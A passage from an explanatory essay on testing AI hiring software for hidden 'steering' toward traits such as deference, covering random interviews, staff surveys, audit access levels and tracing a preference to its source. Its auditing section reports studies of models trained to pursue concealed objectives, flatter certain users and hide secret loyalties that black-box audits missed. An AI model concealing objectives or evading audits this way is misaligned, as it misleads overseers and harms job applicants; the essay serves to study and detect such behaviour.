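An employer can partly test for steering by giving some interviews at random, whatever the applicants' scores, and then comparing the people hired this way with those the software chose. If both groups go through the same later stages, a consistent difference between them is probably due to the software's selection. The employer can decide years later which traits to compare, such as performance, opinions or the number of complaints each group has raised. For traits already visible in the application, the employer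 doesn't need random interviews because it can compare the shortlist with all the applicants.

In a similar experiment by Cowgill, a company let an algorithm override its recruiters in randomly chosen cases when deciding which software engineers to interview. Candidates whom only the algorithm had picked were 14% more likely to pass a double-blind interview than candidates whom both the algorithm and the recruiters had picked. Those hired were also more productive. The experiment measured quality and did not test for a hidden preference, but it shows that a company can randomize part of its hiring and track how the people it hires perform. The double-blind interviews mattered because recruiters deferred to the algorithm's assessment when they learned it.

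Education also has a precedent. In *Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students*, Vos, Wouters and colleagues (2019) compared Dutch medical students admitted through selection with others admitted by lottery.

Small employers cannot learn much this way. Suppose the insurance company interviews 50 people a year, five of them picked at random, and hires one in five of those it interviews. That gives it one randomly picked employee a year and nine others. If half of the random group were deferential, compared with three quarters of the others (a *w* of 3), the company would need about 34 random hires to detect the difference, which would take 34 years. An employer a hundred times larger would have enough after four months, but even it would need seven years to detect a *w* of 1.25.

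Random interviews also seem unfair to the higher-scoring people who lose their places, and Cowgill notes that some people consider deliberate randomization unethical. The drop in the quality of the people interviewed may be small, however. Li and colleagues designed an algorithm that deliberately favoured applicants whose potential was uncertain. They estimated that 27% of the people it chose to interview would have been hired, compared with 32% for an ordinary algorithm and 10% for the company's recruiters. Choosing at random would probably lower quality more than their algorithm did. An employer could limit the drop by randomizing only among applicants near the cut-off, but it would then learn nothing about those the software ranks lowest.

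Human recruiters provide some of this information without an experiment. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, applicants went to randomly assigned screeners, some more lenient than others. Applicants who got an interview only because their screener was lenient can partly substitute for applicants chosen at random. A single tool that applies one standard to everyone removes this variation, so a company that replaces its recruiters with software loses this way of checking the software.

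### Following the staff over several years

The most direct way to test for steering is to check whether the staff is changing. The insurance company could ask its employees the same anonymous questions every year, such as whether they would refuse an instruction they considered improper. It could compare the answers of people hired before and after it introduced the software, or of departments with and without the software. If it surveyed new hires in their first week, it could separate the effect of selection from what people learn on the job.

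A survey can detect a change even if the cause is a preference that every model shares or one that a system hides during tests. But it cannot identify the cause, because a new chief executive, a recession or a scandal could also change the answers. Employees who doubt that the survey is anonymous may not answer honestly.

A survey is also slow to reveal steering. A *w* of 1.25 at hiring alone would raise the deferential share of the staff by only 4.5 percentage points in ten years, and the company would need about 1,900 answers in each survey to detect that. If the software also affected promotions, 23 of 40 senior managers would be deferential by then instead of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A survey is therefore useful mainly for detecting large changes that other tests have missed.

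### What auditors can learn from the model itself

Auditors can also look for a preference inside the model or in the records of how developers built it. How much they can find depends on their access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Possible use in a search for steering |
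|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to submit inputs and see the outputs | Paired tests |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each answer | Finding a preference too weak to change most decisions |
| White-box | The whole model, including its activations, and the ability to retrain it | Finding which traits the model registers and whether they affect its scores |
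| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Finding examples or instructions that reward a trait |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and the choice of inputs affects what the audit finds. A developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying problem. White-box access can sometimes give stronger evidence that a bias is absent. For example, if a model's activations contain no trace of whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to treat the two differently. This would rarely help detect a bias toward deference, because the activations will almost certainly reflect a cover letter's tone, whether or not the model rewards that tone.

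mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a working auditor of algorithms, disagrees. The auditor uses all the historical data available, which shows how a system treated real people, and says that an audit should establish whether something is wrong, not why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit. It points out that auditors can easily query an AI system many times, and that the results reflect how the system actually behaves.

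The blog's argument is convincing for discrimination between known groups, but less convincing for steering. Historical data can reveal a preference only if someone thinks of the right comparison. The cause also matters more for steering, because a person who planted a preference may restore it after the vendor removes it.

Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in models to test how well auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded it during training, even against its developers' wishes, and to conceal this. Four teams with different levels of access then looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

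AI systems can now do some of this work, though less reliably. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts when it worked alone, and in 42% when many copies pooled their findings. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and for searching its training data were essential. Anthropic had used the puzzle to develop the investigator, so these success rates may overstate its ability.

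Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of cases. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator could question each model and then make ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. On the models hardest to audit, the average was 22.2%.

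One of these behaviours closely resembles steering in performance reviews. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and normal feedback to everyone else. An investigator that could only chat with the model rarely found this. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

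The best tools in this study did not read the model's internals, which seems to contradict Casper and colleagues. But the auditor did need more access than an ordinary chat window gives, enough to make the model continue a raw text or speak as the user. A finished hiring product probably wouldn't allow either.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits largely missed a narrow loyalty planted in a model, and did only somewhat better when the auditors knew whom it favoured. Checks of the training data did find the loyalty.

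None of these studies tested hiring software. The investigators also knew there was something to find, whereas someone auditing the insurance company's software would not. A slight preference for deference might be harder to discover than many of the planted behaviours, because no single answer would look strange. But Sheshadri and colleagues observe that confirming a suspicion is much easier than thinking of the right one. A search inside the model could therefore suggest which traits to test, and paired tests could measure their effect.

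### Tracing a preference to its source

Once the company has found a preference, it can run the same pairs through the underlying model, the vendor's product and its own version of that product. If the preference appears only in the company's version, the company's own settings are the likely cause. If it also appears in the underlying model, the cause is probably in the training, and comparing that model with the version from before post-training could show whether post-training introduced it.

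This narrows down who could have caused the preference but does not show whether anyone meant to. To establish intent, investigators need records of who changed the instructions or the training data, and why. Casper and colleagues note that such records can help trace a problem to an intentional choice. Showing that a preference came from the system's own aims would be harder. A preference that benefits the system could also be an accident or the work of a person who benefits too, so investigators would have to rule out both and find evidence of the aim in other situations.

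### Who could run or require each test

| Test | Who could run it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Employer, vendor, or any auditor who can use the tool | Writing realistic pairs |
| Regression or text comparison | Employer, or a vendor that keeps the applications | Coding the files and protecting applicants' privacy |
| Second model | Employer or vendor | Reading the files on which the models disagree |
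| Random advancement | Employer | Interviewing weaker candidates and waiting for results |
| Staff surveys | Employer, perhaps with a trade union | Repeating the survey for years |
| Search of the model or its training data | Model developer, or auditors it admits | Specialist staff and security |

Outside researchers can run paired tests on general-purpose models, but they usually can't reach a vendor's finished product or an employer's settings. The vendor can test the product once for all its clients. But it may not want to publish a bad result, and an insider who planted a preference could also influence the vendor's tests. Employers have the best data on people but don't always have a reason to look for steering, especially if their directors like deferential staff.

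A regulator could add paired tests to the yearly audits that New York already requires. The auditor would write the applications, so the tests would need little new data and employers would not have to collect their applicants' real opinions. The regulator would have to choose which traits to test, but it could keep the pairs secret and change them every year so vendors could not prepare for them. Random advancement would be much harder to require, since it means ordering employers to interview people they do not want.

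Developers fear that auditors with access to a model's internals and training data will leak the model or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests remotely without being able to copy the model, or having them work in secure rooms at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors work on site. Contracts could also bind auditors to secrecy, as they do in financial auditing. Even with these safeguards, developers have strong reasons to limit access unless the law requires it.

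A paired test is the obvious first test for the insurance company because it is cheap and can detect even a small preference. The company would have to repeat it whenever the vendor updates the model, but it could reuse the same pairs.
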